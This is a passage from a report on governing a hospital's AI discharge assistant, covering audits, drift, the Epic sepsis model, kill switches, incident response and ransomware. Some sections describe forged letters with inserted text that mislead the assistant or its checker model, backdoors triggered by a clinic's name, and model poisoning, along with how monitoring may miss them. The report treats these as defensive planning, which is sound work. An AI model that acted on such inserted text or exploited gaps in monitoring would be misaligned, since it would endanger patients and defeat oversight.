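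Doctors can do some work without the AI to help keep their skills. The invented hospital might switch the assistant off for one discharge in 20, or 15 a week. If each takes 12 minutes longer, this adds three hours of work a week, and it gives the hospital a set of human-written instructions to compare with the AI's. It may not preserve skill, however. The Polish doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it. The practice might be more useful if a senior doctor reviewed the 15 sets of instructions each week and discussed what was missing. Junior doctors should probably do more than one in 20, since they are still learning what a good discharge plan looks like.

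## Monitoring performance and telling a fault from an attack

A doctor who reviews the discharge assistant's drafts sees one patient at a time, so she may not notice that the drafts have got worse over a month. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. As the researchers cut the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. Forming their own view first did not help. In the last step, the physicians who did so scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

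The study tested one skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. But most real declines are more gradual than the one in the study, which should make them harder to notice. The hospital therefore has to measure the assistant's performance rather than wait for complaints.

### What to record and who reads it

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording enough to reconstruct a decision, rather than documenting everything in self-defence. For the discharge assistant, that means six kinds of record:

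| Record | What it contains | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The notes, results and letters the model read, and where each came from | IT security, when a draft looks wrong |
| Outputs | Draft instructions and proposed medication changes | A pharmacist and a senior nurse, who audit a sample each week |
| Model version | The assistant's release and the underlying model | IT security, at every change |
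| Actions | Bookings, and requests that the approval gate blocked | IT security, daily |
| Overrides | Drafts that doctors refused or changed | The clinical manager, weekly |
| Outcomes | Medication errors, missed visits and returns to hospital | The clinical governance committee, monthly |

Every record about a patient's case needs the same case number and an exact time, so that an investigator can follow the patient from the scanned letter to the booking. IT security should keep a copy of these records where neither the assistant's account nor a ward login can edit it.

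Somebody also has to act on the figures. In the US health department's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI made more than one group or person accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Four evaluators may catch more problems than one would, but each can assume that another has read the report. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) calls unclear responsibilities of this kind an "accountability vacuum". The invented hospital could avoid one by sending all the weekly figures to the clinical manager and giving her the authority to restrict the assistant.

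### Drift and silent updates

A model's performance can drift even if nobody has changed the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in patients and practice as possible causes, along with changes in devices, coding systems and the data that other systems supply. For example, if the laboratory starts reporting kidney results in a different unit, the discharge assistant might then misjudge doses.

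The area under the curve (AUC) is a standard measure of a prediction model's performance. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who does not. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Some variation in AUC over time is normal. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 model whose AUC stayed around 0.70 for 19 weeks after launch but varied between 0.66 and 0.74. A manager who saw only the fall from 0.74 to 0.66 might mistake it for drift.

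Unannounced updates are easier to catch. Contracts can require notice, and the hospital can also run the same 50 invented patients through the assistant every night. It should run each case several times and compare decisions, such as the dose or the date of the visit, rather than wording. If an invented patient with failing kidneys has always got a reduced dose and stops getting one, somebody should call the supplier, even if the version number is the same. The hospital should also restart the count of errors in its weekly audits after any material update.

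### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented case of a hospital model that performed worse than its users expected. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked its scores against what happened in 38,455 past hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, but Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

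At the alert threshold the researchers chose, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases. It still raised an alert for 18% of all patients, and about one in eight of the flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had already started treating many of the patients it caught. In only 7% of the sepsis cases did the model flag a patient whom doctors had not treated promptly.

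Epic replied that the study was hypothetical and ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The reply is partly fair, since a lower threshold would have caught more cases, though with more false alarms. But changing the threshold could not have raised the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Hospitals also could not retrain the first version on their own patients, because its weights were fixed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

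In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set the threshold for each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

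| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which ran in the background on the same patients and had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. But a hospital cannot copy another's settings, because a threshold of 35 would have missed many of the cases that Michigan caught at 14. The last two columns show why a supplier and a ward can disagree in good faith about false alarms. In Oregon, one in four flagged patients had sepsis at some point in their stay, but a nurse who responded to every alert would have found that only about one alert in 26 was followed by sepsis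 within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate.

The 60% also overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model caught. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of the total (60% of the remaining 70%). Doctors may well have recognised sepsis in many of the excluded patients, who were already ill on arrival. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

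As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version of the sepsis model, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one. Hospital staff who have read about the improved model should therefore check which version their hospital has.

### When a good warning distorts its own test

Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, of whom 25 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Nurses respond quickly, and ten of the 25 never become ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis. The records now show 15 correct alerts instead of 25, so the model looks less accurate because its alerts led to early treatment. If the supplier retrains the model on those records, the model may learn that patients like the ten are at low risk.

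The distortion can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Researchers usually identify sepsis from signs of organ failure together with orders for antibiotics and a culture, which tests for infection. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, and a patient with another cause of organ failure then counts as a sepsis case that the model predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and the old version had already been sending alerts.

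The model can also rely on signs of what doctors already suspect. The first version treated antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, but a doctor who orders antibiotics has usually already thought of infection.

Running the model silently avoids the distortion, since an alert that nobody sees cannot change care. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of Epic's second version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The model's AUC was 0.89 under the sepsis definition the hospitals had used to train it. When the researchers used only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common early step when sepsis is suspected, the AUC fell to 0.75. Part of the model's apparent skill may therefore come from using signs that doctors already suspected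 sepsis.

Under two other standard definitions of sepsis, the same scores had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.85. A hospital that changes its definition halfway through the year could see apparent drift in a model that hasn't changed. Dutta and colleagues checked performance weekly for over five months and found no drift, though nobody was acting on the alerts during that time.

A silent run is harder once staff depend on a model. The hospital can instead track results that an alert cannot create by itself, such as sepsis deaths and the time from arrival to antibiotics. The discharge assistant has a similar problem. If it suggests a follow-up call for a patient at risk of readmission and the call keeps her at home, the suggestion looks unnecessary in hindsight.

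### How many hospitals test on their own patients

Chang and colleagues give the latest national figures, from a 2024 survey. Among US hospitals with predictive AI, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% had checked for bias and 79% monitored models after launch. The shares that did so for all or most of their models were 71%, 57% and 58%. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the question covered data from the respondent's "hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes because its group had tested the model at a large one.

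*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* and *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* both state that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models. That figure counts only hospitals that monitored all or most of their models, so it makes hospitals look more negligent than they said they were. For monitoring after launch, 18% of respondents answered "don't know", leaving only about 3% who said that their hospital did none. The "don't know" answers may be more worrying than the 58.1% figure, because the respondent was usually the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. The survey questions covered only predictive AI, so they don't show how many hospitals check AI-written notes or discharge summaries.

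*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the studies had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil does not name the review, so readers cannot check how it chose the studies or what it counted as formal. Many papers also stop covering a system soon after launch, and a hospital may have had oversight that nobody wrote up. The finding therefore does not show that oversight stops, but it is a reason to ask who oversees a system now.

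### How many drafts to audit

Suppose that 2% of the discharge assistant's drafts are seriously wrong, and the manager wants to know if the rate doubles. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to 4%. By the normal approximation, the number of randomly chosen drafts she needs is

n = [1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96)]² ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 390.

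The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. At 100 audits a week, this takes roughly four weeks, and the alarm goes off if the auditors find 13 or more serious errors. If each audit takes ten minutes, the auditors need about 17 hours a week.

In those four weeks, the assistant would write 1,200 drafts, of which 48 would be seriously wrong instead of 24. If doctors catch 60% of the errors, about ten more would reach patients than before. Auditors can detect larger changes much sooner. To detect a jump from 2% to 10%, they need only about 40 drafts, less than half a week's work. A hospital with 15 discharges a week would need six months to collect 390 drafts even if it audited every one, so it should pool its audits with neighbouring hospitals that use the same version of the assistant.

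The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows the original rate. If the 2% is an estimate from an earlier audit, a fair comparison needs about 900 drafts from before and 900 from after. A manager who repeats the four-week test all year has about an even chance of at least one false alarm, even if the rate stays the same.

### Random audits, targeted audits and a second model

Only a random audit measures the overall error rate, but most of the drafts it covers are good. A targeted audit covers drafts where errors are likely or dangerous. On the earlier assumption that half of the six serious errors each week occur among 40 discharges with insulin or a blood thinner, auditing those 40 would find three errors, whereas 40 random drafts would contain about 0.8. The targeted result cannot be compared with the 2% error rate, however. If the auditors move 40 of their 100 weekly audits to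 insulin and blood thinners, they need six and a half weeks to collect 390 random ones.

Another language model can check all 300 drafts every week, which no pharmacist has time to do. But Fox and colleagues found that the number of errors it reports depends heavily on its instructions. A forged letter that misleads the assistant may also mislead the checker, and could even include text aimed at it. The checker's supplier can also update it, so a jump in flagged drafts may reflect a change in the checker rather than the assistant.

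The checker is therefore more useful for spotting trends than for passing individual drafts. If it usually flags 10% of drafts and this week flags 20%, the auditors should investigate. IT security can test whether the checker itself has changed by giving it the same set of old drafts every week. The auditors should also keep reading some of the drafts it passed, to find problems it missed.

### Signs that a fault may be an attack

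Drift usually builds up gradually and affects many kinds of patient. An attack may look different, but each of the usual signs also has innocent explanations:

| Sign | Possible attack | Possible fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors begin suddenly | Someone altered the model or planted a document | An update, or a new unit in laboratory results | Version log, and the time of the first bad draft |
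| Errors cluster in one source or patient group | Forged letters, or a backdoor that a clinic's name triggers | A clinic's new letter template, which the scanner misreads | The original letters |
| Unusual access | A stolen login | New night staff, or maintenance by the supplier | Account, device and time, and the supplier's work orders |
| The same wrong recommendation recurs | Inserted text that promotes one drug | A mistake in a guideline that the assistant looks up | The passage behind each recommendation |

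People see patterns in small numbers, so a cluster of errors needs to be checked against chance. Suppose five of the 13 serious errors involve patients from one clinic, which sends the hospital 5% of its patients. If the errors had nothing to do with the clinic, the chance of five or more involving its patients would be about 1 in 3,500. With 20 clinics of that size, the chance that at least one would have five or more is about 1 in 175. This is strong evidence that something about the clinic's patients or letters is linked to the errors, but a forger and a bad template could produce the same count.

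The nightly run of invented patients helps narrow down the cause. If their results also change, somebody has probably changed the model or its settings, with or without permission. If their results stay the same while real patients' drafts get worse, the cause is more likely to be in what the assistant reads. A backdoor in the model could also produce this second pattern, because the invented patients' records may not contain its trigger.

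Performance data sometimes cannot distinguish a fault from an attack. A laboratory value that an intruder changed leads to the same wrong dose as one from a badly calibrated analyser. If someone poisoned a model before the hospital bought it, its errors are part of the baseline and have no sudden onset. An attacker can also imitate drift by adding a few false letters a month.

Logs can settle many of these cases. If the log shows that the analyser sent a potassium result of 4.1 and that a ward login changed it to 6.1 at 2 a.m., the analyser did not cause the error. If a dose came from a sentence in a scanned letter, staff can phone the clinic to ask whether it wrote the letter. But logs record what an account did, not why. A pharmacist who changes a value by mistake leaves the same entry as one who means harm, so someone has to speak to the pharmacist. Until the hospital knows the cause,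 it should keep the evidence as it would for an attack, because it cannot recover deleted logs if the cause turns out to be one.

### Thresholds for inquiry, restriction and suspension

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, concludes that researchers still need to clarify which measurements should trigger action. The hospital must therefore choose its own thresholds, and should do so before it sees the results, so that nobody has a reason to explain them away. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an AI's actions when the conditions that support them no longer hold. The hospital could set the following thresholds for the discharge assistant.

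An inquiry starts if there are 13 serious errors in 390 random audits, three in any batch of 40, or an unexplained change in the nightly test. A sharp rise or fall in how often doctors refuse drafts should also trigger one, because a fall may mean that they have stopped reading them. The batches of 40 would cause about six false alarms a year, which is acceptable if each inquiry takes the clinical manager and one person from IT security an hour with the logs.

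**Restriction** applies when the errors are confined to one source or task. If they all come from one clinic's letters, the assistant stops reading those letters. If they involve bookings, a clerk goes back to approving each one, which moves bookings from A3 to A2. Two serious errors of the same kind in a week should be enough to justify a restriction without waiting for statistical proof, since it causes little disruption and is easy to reverse.

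**Suspension** is for problems whose extent nobody can establish. One event can justify it, such as evidence that an outsider has used the assistant's account, a log with missing hours, or an unexplained dangerous dose that reached a patient. But suspension adds work, and tired staff make mistakes too. If writing instructions by hand takes 12 minutes longer per patient, 300 discharges a week add 60 hours of work. A hospital with a well-practised fallback can therefore set a lower threshold for suspension than one that has never tried working without the assistant.

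## Stopping the AI, continuing care and handling the incident

The discharge assistant keeps writing drafts after it crosses a threshold for suspension, until somebody stops it. If serious errors rise from 2% to 4% of drafts and nobody notices for four weeks, about ten extra errors reach patients, even though doctors catch 60% of serious errors.

The table shows what happens if the hospital notices sooner or never lets the assistant draft for patients on insulin or blood thinners. Those patients account for 40 of the 300 weekly discharges and, on the earlier assumption, half of the serious errors.

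| Situation | Drafts | Extra serious errors | Extra errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks, all patients | 1,200 | 24 | 9.6 |
| Two weeks, all patients | 600 | 12 | 4.8 |
| One day, all patients | 43 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Four weeks, no insulin or blood thinners | 1,040 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Two weeks, no insulin or blood thinners | 520 | 6 | 2.4 |

To detect the rise in two weeks, the auditors would have to read about 200 random drafts a week instead of 100, which takes another 17 hours. Excluding the dangerous drugs prevents as many errors and takes about eight hours a week, because staff write 40 sets of instructions by hand. It also works before anyone has noticed a problem. The calculation assumes that staff make no extra mistakes in those 40, and the hospital should check that assumption. The hospital can realistically detect a change within a day only if it is sudden and shows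 up in the nightly run of invented patients.

Delay after a fault is detected adds to the number of errors that reach patients. If a nurse reports a fault on Friday evening and nobody dares to act until Monday morning, about 86 more patients go home. That means 0.7 more errors reaching patients if the fault raises the error rate by two percentage points, or seven more if it affects 20% of drafts.

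### Who may stop it, and how much to switch off

The nurse in charge of a ward, the duty pharmacist, the doctor on call and the IT specialist on call should each be able to stop the assistant at any hour without asking permission. Managers should not punish staff who stop it in good faith, even if the stop proves needless and staff have to write by hand for a few hours, because somebody may be injured if it is stopped too late. Restarting it should require both the clinical manager and the head of IT security.

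ASHE, a society for hospital engineers, published a warning that criminals can use AI to imitate an executive's voice and persuade an IT help desk to reset a password. Criminals could use the same trick to get the assistant restarted. IT staff should therefore call back on a number they already have before acting on any telephone request to turn the assistant on.

The hospital can switch off more or less of the system:

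| Switched off | What still works | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| One function, such as bookings | Drafts and suggestions | The errors are confined to one task |
| Write access | Doctors can read suggestions, but the assistant cannot change the record or calendar | Its actions are wrong, and its summaries still seem sound |
| The model | The record system, without any AI drafts | Nobody knows how far the errors extend |
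| The network link | Only equipment that can run without the outside connection | An intruder may be using the connection |

A nurse on a night shift cannot work out which type of shutdown fits, so the nurse's stop button should switch off the model. The IT specialist can then restore some functions or disable more. Only IT security and the hospital's duty manager should cut the network link, because this may also cut off access to laboratory results, scans and the patient record.

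### Why an AI inside the record is harder to stop

IT staff can stop a separate tool, such as a transcription app, by closing its account, and the record system will keep running. The discharge assistant, however, shares screens, logins and usually a supplier with the record system. The supplier may control the only switch, or may have built one switch for several functions, so that stopping the assistant also turns off something the ward needs. The contract should require a separate switch that hospital staff can use themselves, and the hospital should test it before using the assistant with patients.

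Other tools may depend on the assistant. If the nurses' list of follow-up calls comes from its suggestions, stopping it leaves the list empty, and a nurse may conclude that nobody needs a call. The danger is greater with a sepsis model, because staff see no alerts whether the model is off or no patient has sepsis. The screen has to show plainly that the tool is off.

Stopping the assistant also leaves its earlier work in place. Doctors have signed its drafts and copied sentences from them into new notes. Staff can trace that text only if the record system has labelled it as AI-written from the start.

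### Telling staff, cancelling actions and keeping evidence

Staff need to hear about the stop through a channel that does not depend on the hospital's network. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies from 13 countries, reports that hospitals under attack lost email, paging and landline phones. Some clinicians turned to Gmail and social media, which put patients' privacy at risk. A text message to staff phones, with a printed notice on each ward as backup, should tell staff what is off, when it was stopped, what to do with a draft already on the screen, and whom to call.

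The stop button may not cancel requests that the assistant has already sent. IT security should revoke its key, hold everything in its queue and block anyone from signing the waiting drafts. Otherwise the queue may start running again when the system comes back online. A clerk then checks the bookings made since the trouble began, up to 86 a day at two per patient. Nobody should delete the bad drafts, because investigators will need them.

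Before anyone repairs the assistant, IT security copies the logs, the settings, the version numbers and the letters that the model read. It also asks the supplier in writing to keep its own logs and the exact model, since an update could replace the faulty version. If an intruder may have used one of the hospital's computers, disconnecting it from the network but leaving it on preserves evidence in its memory that switching it off would erase. If malicious software is spreading between machines, however, switching them off may be the better choice, even though some evidence would be lost.

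### Finding the patients

Investigators search the period from the last time the assistant was shown to work properly until staff stopped it, looking for whatever the bad drafts have in common. If the common factor is letters from one clinic that sends 5% of the patients, they have about 60 of the 1,200 discharges to check. If they find no pattern, all 1,200 patients may be affected.

The hospital should then start with the patients for whom an error would be most dangerous, the 160 from the four weeks who take insulin or a blood thinner. A pharmacist can spend ten minutes on each, comparing the instructions with the earlier medication list and phoning when they disagree. This takes about 27 hours and covers half of the serious errors, and two pharmacists could finish in two days. Someone other than the pharmacists has to track the legal deadlines for notifying patients and regulators, which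 may already be running.

### What to prove before restart

A restart is safe only when the hospital can show several things:

1. Investigators know the cause, or have ruled out an intruder as far as the logs allow.
2. The repaired version passes the nightly run of invented patients and withstands the inserted text that misled the old one. If the hospital restored an older version instead, it passes the same tests.
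3. The old keys and passwords no longer work.
4. Staff have entered the notes they wrote on paper. The assistant would otherwise draft instructions from a record with several days missing, perhaps including a new allergy.

Slides on ransomware attacks from OHSU (2025), a university health system in Oregon, list further obstacles. Backups may be corrupt, and a hospital may recover only 65% of its data from the clean ones. Outside companies may demand independent certification before they reconnect. A hospital should ask its record supplier in advance what proof the supplier would want, because arranging an outside inspection during an emergency could take weeks.

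The hospital can restart the assistant on one ward first, with a clerk approving every booking, before restoring its old permissions. If nobody finds the cause of the errors but they were mild, the hospital can restart it with narrower permissions and more audits. An unexplained dangerous dose, however, is a good reason to leave the assistant off.

### What ransomware does to patients

The best evidence on losing access to hospital computers comes from attacks with ransomware, malicious software that locks users out of their systems until the victim pays. Published accounts of the attacks and outages described here report no attack on an AI system, but they show what happens to care when hospital computers are unavailable, whatever the cause.

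*Hacked to Pieces?*, by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, links a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The data cover 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The paper compares the attacked hospitals with others attacked at least five weeks later. This is a sensible control group because attacked hospitals differ from those that are not attacked. An earlier version by McGlave and colleagues found that they were larger and less often rural.

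In the first week of an attack, the number of patients treated fell by 17% to 24%, then recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). If three in 100 such patients would normally die, about four would die during an attack. It matters that this figure covers only patients already admitted, because ambulances go elsewhere during an attack, which changes who arrives. Straw and colleagues cite an estimate of 69 to 76 deaths over the six years from the same research, but it covers only Medicare patients.

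Nearby hospitals take in the displaced patients. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff and colleagues found longer waits, more ambulance arrivals and more patients leaving on their own initiative. It is less clear whether patients there die more often. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths among patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals, but another study in Straw's review found that survival with good brain function after a cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near an attacked one. Both findings could be true, since cardiac arrests are a tiny share of admissions. The 4.5% may also be based on very few people, as one survivor among 22 patients would give that figure.

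*What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* reports that admissions fall by similar percentages in the first week of an attack, 14.7% at rural hospitals and 16.9% at urban ones. But the distance and travel time to the nearest hospital that is still working are four to seven times greater for a rural hospital.

The harms in Straw's review show where a fallback tends to fail. Clinicians reconstructed chemotherapy doses from memory. If staff missed an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to discover it on the ward. Laboratories received more specimens with the wrong name or case number. More than half of the 316 harms were reported in Reddit posts, where nobody can confirm the details, but some posters feared for their jobs if they reported problems through official channels.

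Stopping one discharge assistant is far less dangerous than any of this if patient records, scanners and the laboratory keep working. The mortality figures are mainly relevant to deciding whether to cut the network link.

### Failures that begin at a supplier

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disabled computers around the world. No attacker was involved. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reported disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34.0%), based on scans of their internet-facing systems. Of the services with a measured recovery time, 58.1% were back within six hours and 7.8% were out for more than two days. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reported that more than a fifth of the outages involved services that patients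 used directly. Such scans cannot detect a failed bedside computer or show whether a patient was harmed.

The effects of the February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare lasted much longer. Change, part of UnitedHealth Group, is the main provider of more than 100 critical functions in US health care. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* describes how the attack disrupted clinical work and checks on patients' eligibility, and threatened providers' solvency. Hospitals were affected even though no intruder had entered their own systems.

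When a supplier fails, the hospital has nothing to repair and can only wait and work around the missing service. The discharge assistant would stop in the same way if the company that runs its language model had an outage. AHA (2025) advises hospitals to prepare to work without critical outside services for 30 days or longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals forced onto downtime procedures by an attack stay on them for more than 24 days on average, which supports preparing for a long outage even if 30 days may sound excessive after CrowdStrike.

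### New Mexico and the count since 2022

On Monday 26 October 2026, employees of the University of New Mexico Health System received a phone alert telling them to turn off and unplug every desktop computer and take their mobile devices off the hospital Wi-Fi. For about two hours, the health system sent ambulances to other hospitals in Albuquerque and Santa Fe (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*), leaving the state without its only trauma centre for the most serious injuries. The health system also cancelled appointments at its more than 30 clinics. ABC News carried the first account in *Cybersecurity issue forces New Mexico hospital to divert patients and close clinics* (2026).

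Appointments resumed the next day. By Wednesday every facility was working again, and the university had paid no ransom (Greig, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*, 2026). The gang, which calls itself BYOD, claimed to have reached 36,000 machines. Officials said the attack hit only end-user devices, not core servers (EMS1, *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances*, 2026). If they are right, that would help explain the fast recovery. The early order to unplug may also have helped. The gang apologised and offered free decryption keys, so it is harder to know how much of the recovery was the hospital's doing. An attack on the University of Mississippi Medical Center in March had disrupted care for weeks.

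The Health Management Academy, an organisation for health system executives, counted 65 cyberattacks that disrupted care at US hospitals from January 2022 to September 2026, or about one a month. Staff had to work on paper in 58 of them, and hospitals postponed care in 28 and diverted ambulances in 26. Van Alstin (2026), in *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*, writes that the academy used public reports and left out incidents at suppliers. The true number is therefore higher, and the count does not include Change Healthcare, CrowdStrike or the October attack in New Mexico.

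### How attackers' AI shortens the time to patch

When a software maker releases a patch for a security flaw, it also helps attackers find the flaw on unpatched machines. Suppose a hospital takes 14 days to test and install a patch. If criminals need 30 days to build a working attack, the patch will be installed in time, but if AI cuts that to three days, the hospital is exposed for 11 days. ASHE describes criminals who use AI to scan networks, find weaknesses and write malicious software, and who can now "hack before we patch".

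Old medical devices are the hardest to patch. A hospital usually cannot change the software in an infusion pump or a scanner itself. It has to wait for the manufacturer to test a patch, then take the device out of use to install it, and the manufacturer may have stopped writing patches for old models. Such equipment is most concentrated in intensive care, where ventilators, monitors, pumps and dialysis machines share a network. The hospital can move devices it cannot patch to a separate network and allow only the connections they need, but the lasting solution is to replace them. In October 2026 the White House began Project Lifeline 250, a six-month pilot in which technology companies help rural hospitals find and replace risky old devices, and supply backup equipment after an attack.

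People disagree about how much AI helps attackers in practice. John Riggi, the hospital association's cyber security adviser, argues in Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest* (August 2026) that AI is making the situation worse. He cites the FBI's count of 460 ransomware attacks on health care in 2025, more than on any other critical sector. Reports of health data breaches also rose for a third year, to 776. But the academy's count of attacks that disrupted care peaked at 21 in 2023, then fell to 13 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and eight in the first nine months of 2026.

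If AI had made it much easier to shut down a hospital, that last series should probably have started to rise. Gangs' growing preference for stealing data, faster containment by hospitals, or disruptions that never become public could also explain why it has not. None of these counts separates attacks that used AI from those that did not, so they cannot show how much AI helps criminals. Even if it helps them only modestly, a hospital that needs 14 days to patch an internet-facing system is taking a large risk.

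### Choosing a fallback and rehearsing it

The invented hospital has four ways to keep discharging patients without the assistant:

| Fallback | Main advantage | Main weakness | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Works without power to a single computer | Slow, and staff miss allergies and old doses | One ward writes every discharge on paper for a day |
| Older rule-based tool | Fills a template from fixed fields, so false text in a letter cannot mislead it | Ignores everything in letters and notes, and needs the record system | Run it monthly on the 50 invented patients |
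| Second supplier | Keeps most of the speed | Expensive, and may rent the same language model | Use it for real on one ward for a day each quarter |
| Reduced service | Gives staff time to work safely | Other patients wait or travel further | Practise with neighbouring hospitals, including who decides |

If only the assistant is off, the rule-based tool is the best first choice, because the record still works and staff can read the letters themselves. The tool must not depend on the assistant's model or its supplier's servers. In a full outage, only paper and reduced service remain, and the hospital will probably need both. Paper needs preparation, such as a computer off the main network that prints each ward's medication and allergy lists every few hours. A paper form that starts with allergies would help with one of the failures in Straw's review.

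The hospital should base any cut in service on the amount of extra work. At 12 extra minutes per patient, 30 days without the assistant would add about 260 hours, or nearly nine hours a day. One extra nurse or doctor per day could cover that. If the laboratory and the record were also down, each discharge would take far longer, and the hospital would have to postpone planned admissions.

Few hospitals seem ready for even a short outage. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* reports that only 14% of 284 surveyed buyers of security products for European hospitals were confident that they could lose access to health records for 72 hours without risk to patients. Confidence is a rough measure of readiness, but 72 hours is far shorter than the 30 days that the American Hospital Association recommends preparing for.

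Geller (2026), in *Healthcare sector faces persistent supply-chain security, identity management challenges*, describes a report urging doctors and nurses to train for cyberattacks as firefighters train for major fires, even if they expect them to be rare. Mass General Brigham, which was hit by the CrowdStrike failure, prepares partly by updating its procedures for working without the internet or the electronic health record (Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*). Practice matters more once staff use an AI every day, because some may no longer be used to writing discharge plans without it.

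A useful drill for the discharge assistant starts at night, with the clinical manager unreachable. Observers measure how long the nurse in charge takes to stop the assistant, how many staff learn of the stop within 15 minutes, and whether the clerk finds every pending booking. The next morning, a pharmacist checks the handwritten instructions for missing warnings and wrong doses. Senior staff should stand by throughout and end the drill if a patient is at risk. The hospital should also practise restarting the assistant, because a tired team that wants it back may skip the checks.

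## Meeting legal duties and settling who is answerable

A hospital that has stopped a faulty AI assistant and traced the affected patients may still have to justify its actions to a regulator, a patient or a court. No single law covers hospital AI in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. A hospital's duties come from medical device, privacy, cyber security and negligence law, and several were changing in late 2026.

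### Was the product secure?

US device law puts the duty to secure a medical device mainly on the manufacturer. Since 2023, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to companies seeking permission to sell a new medical device that contains software and can connect to the internet. They must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws and a list of the software's components. These requirements do not apply to an infusion pump that a hospital bought in 2015 or to software that is not a medical device.

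The discharge assistant might not be a medical device, because in 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support from device law. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that exempt software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, and must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations so that they need not rely mainly on it. The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out how the agency interprets the exemption but is not legally binding.

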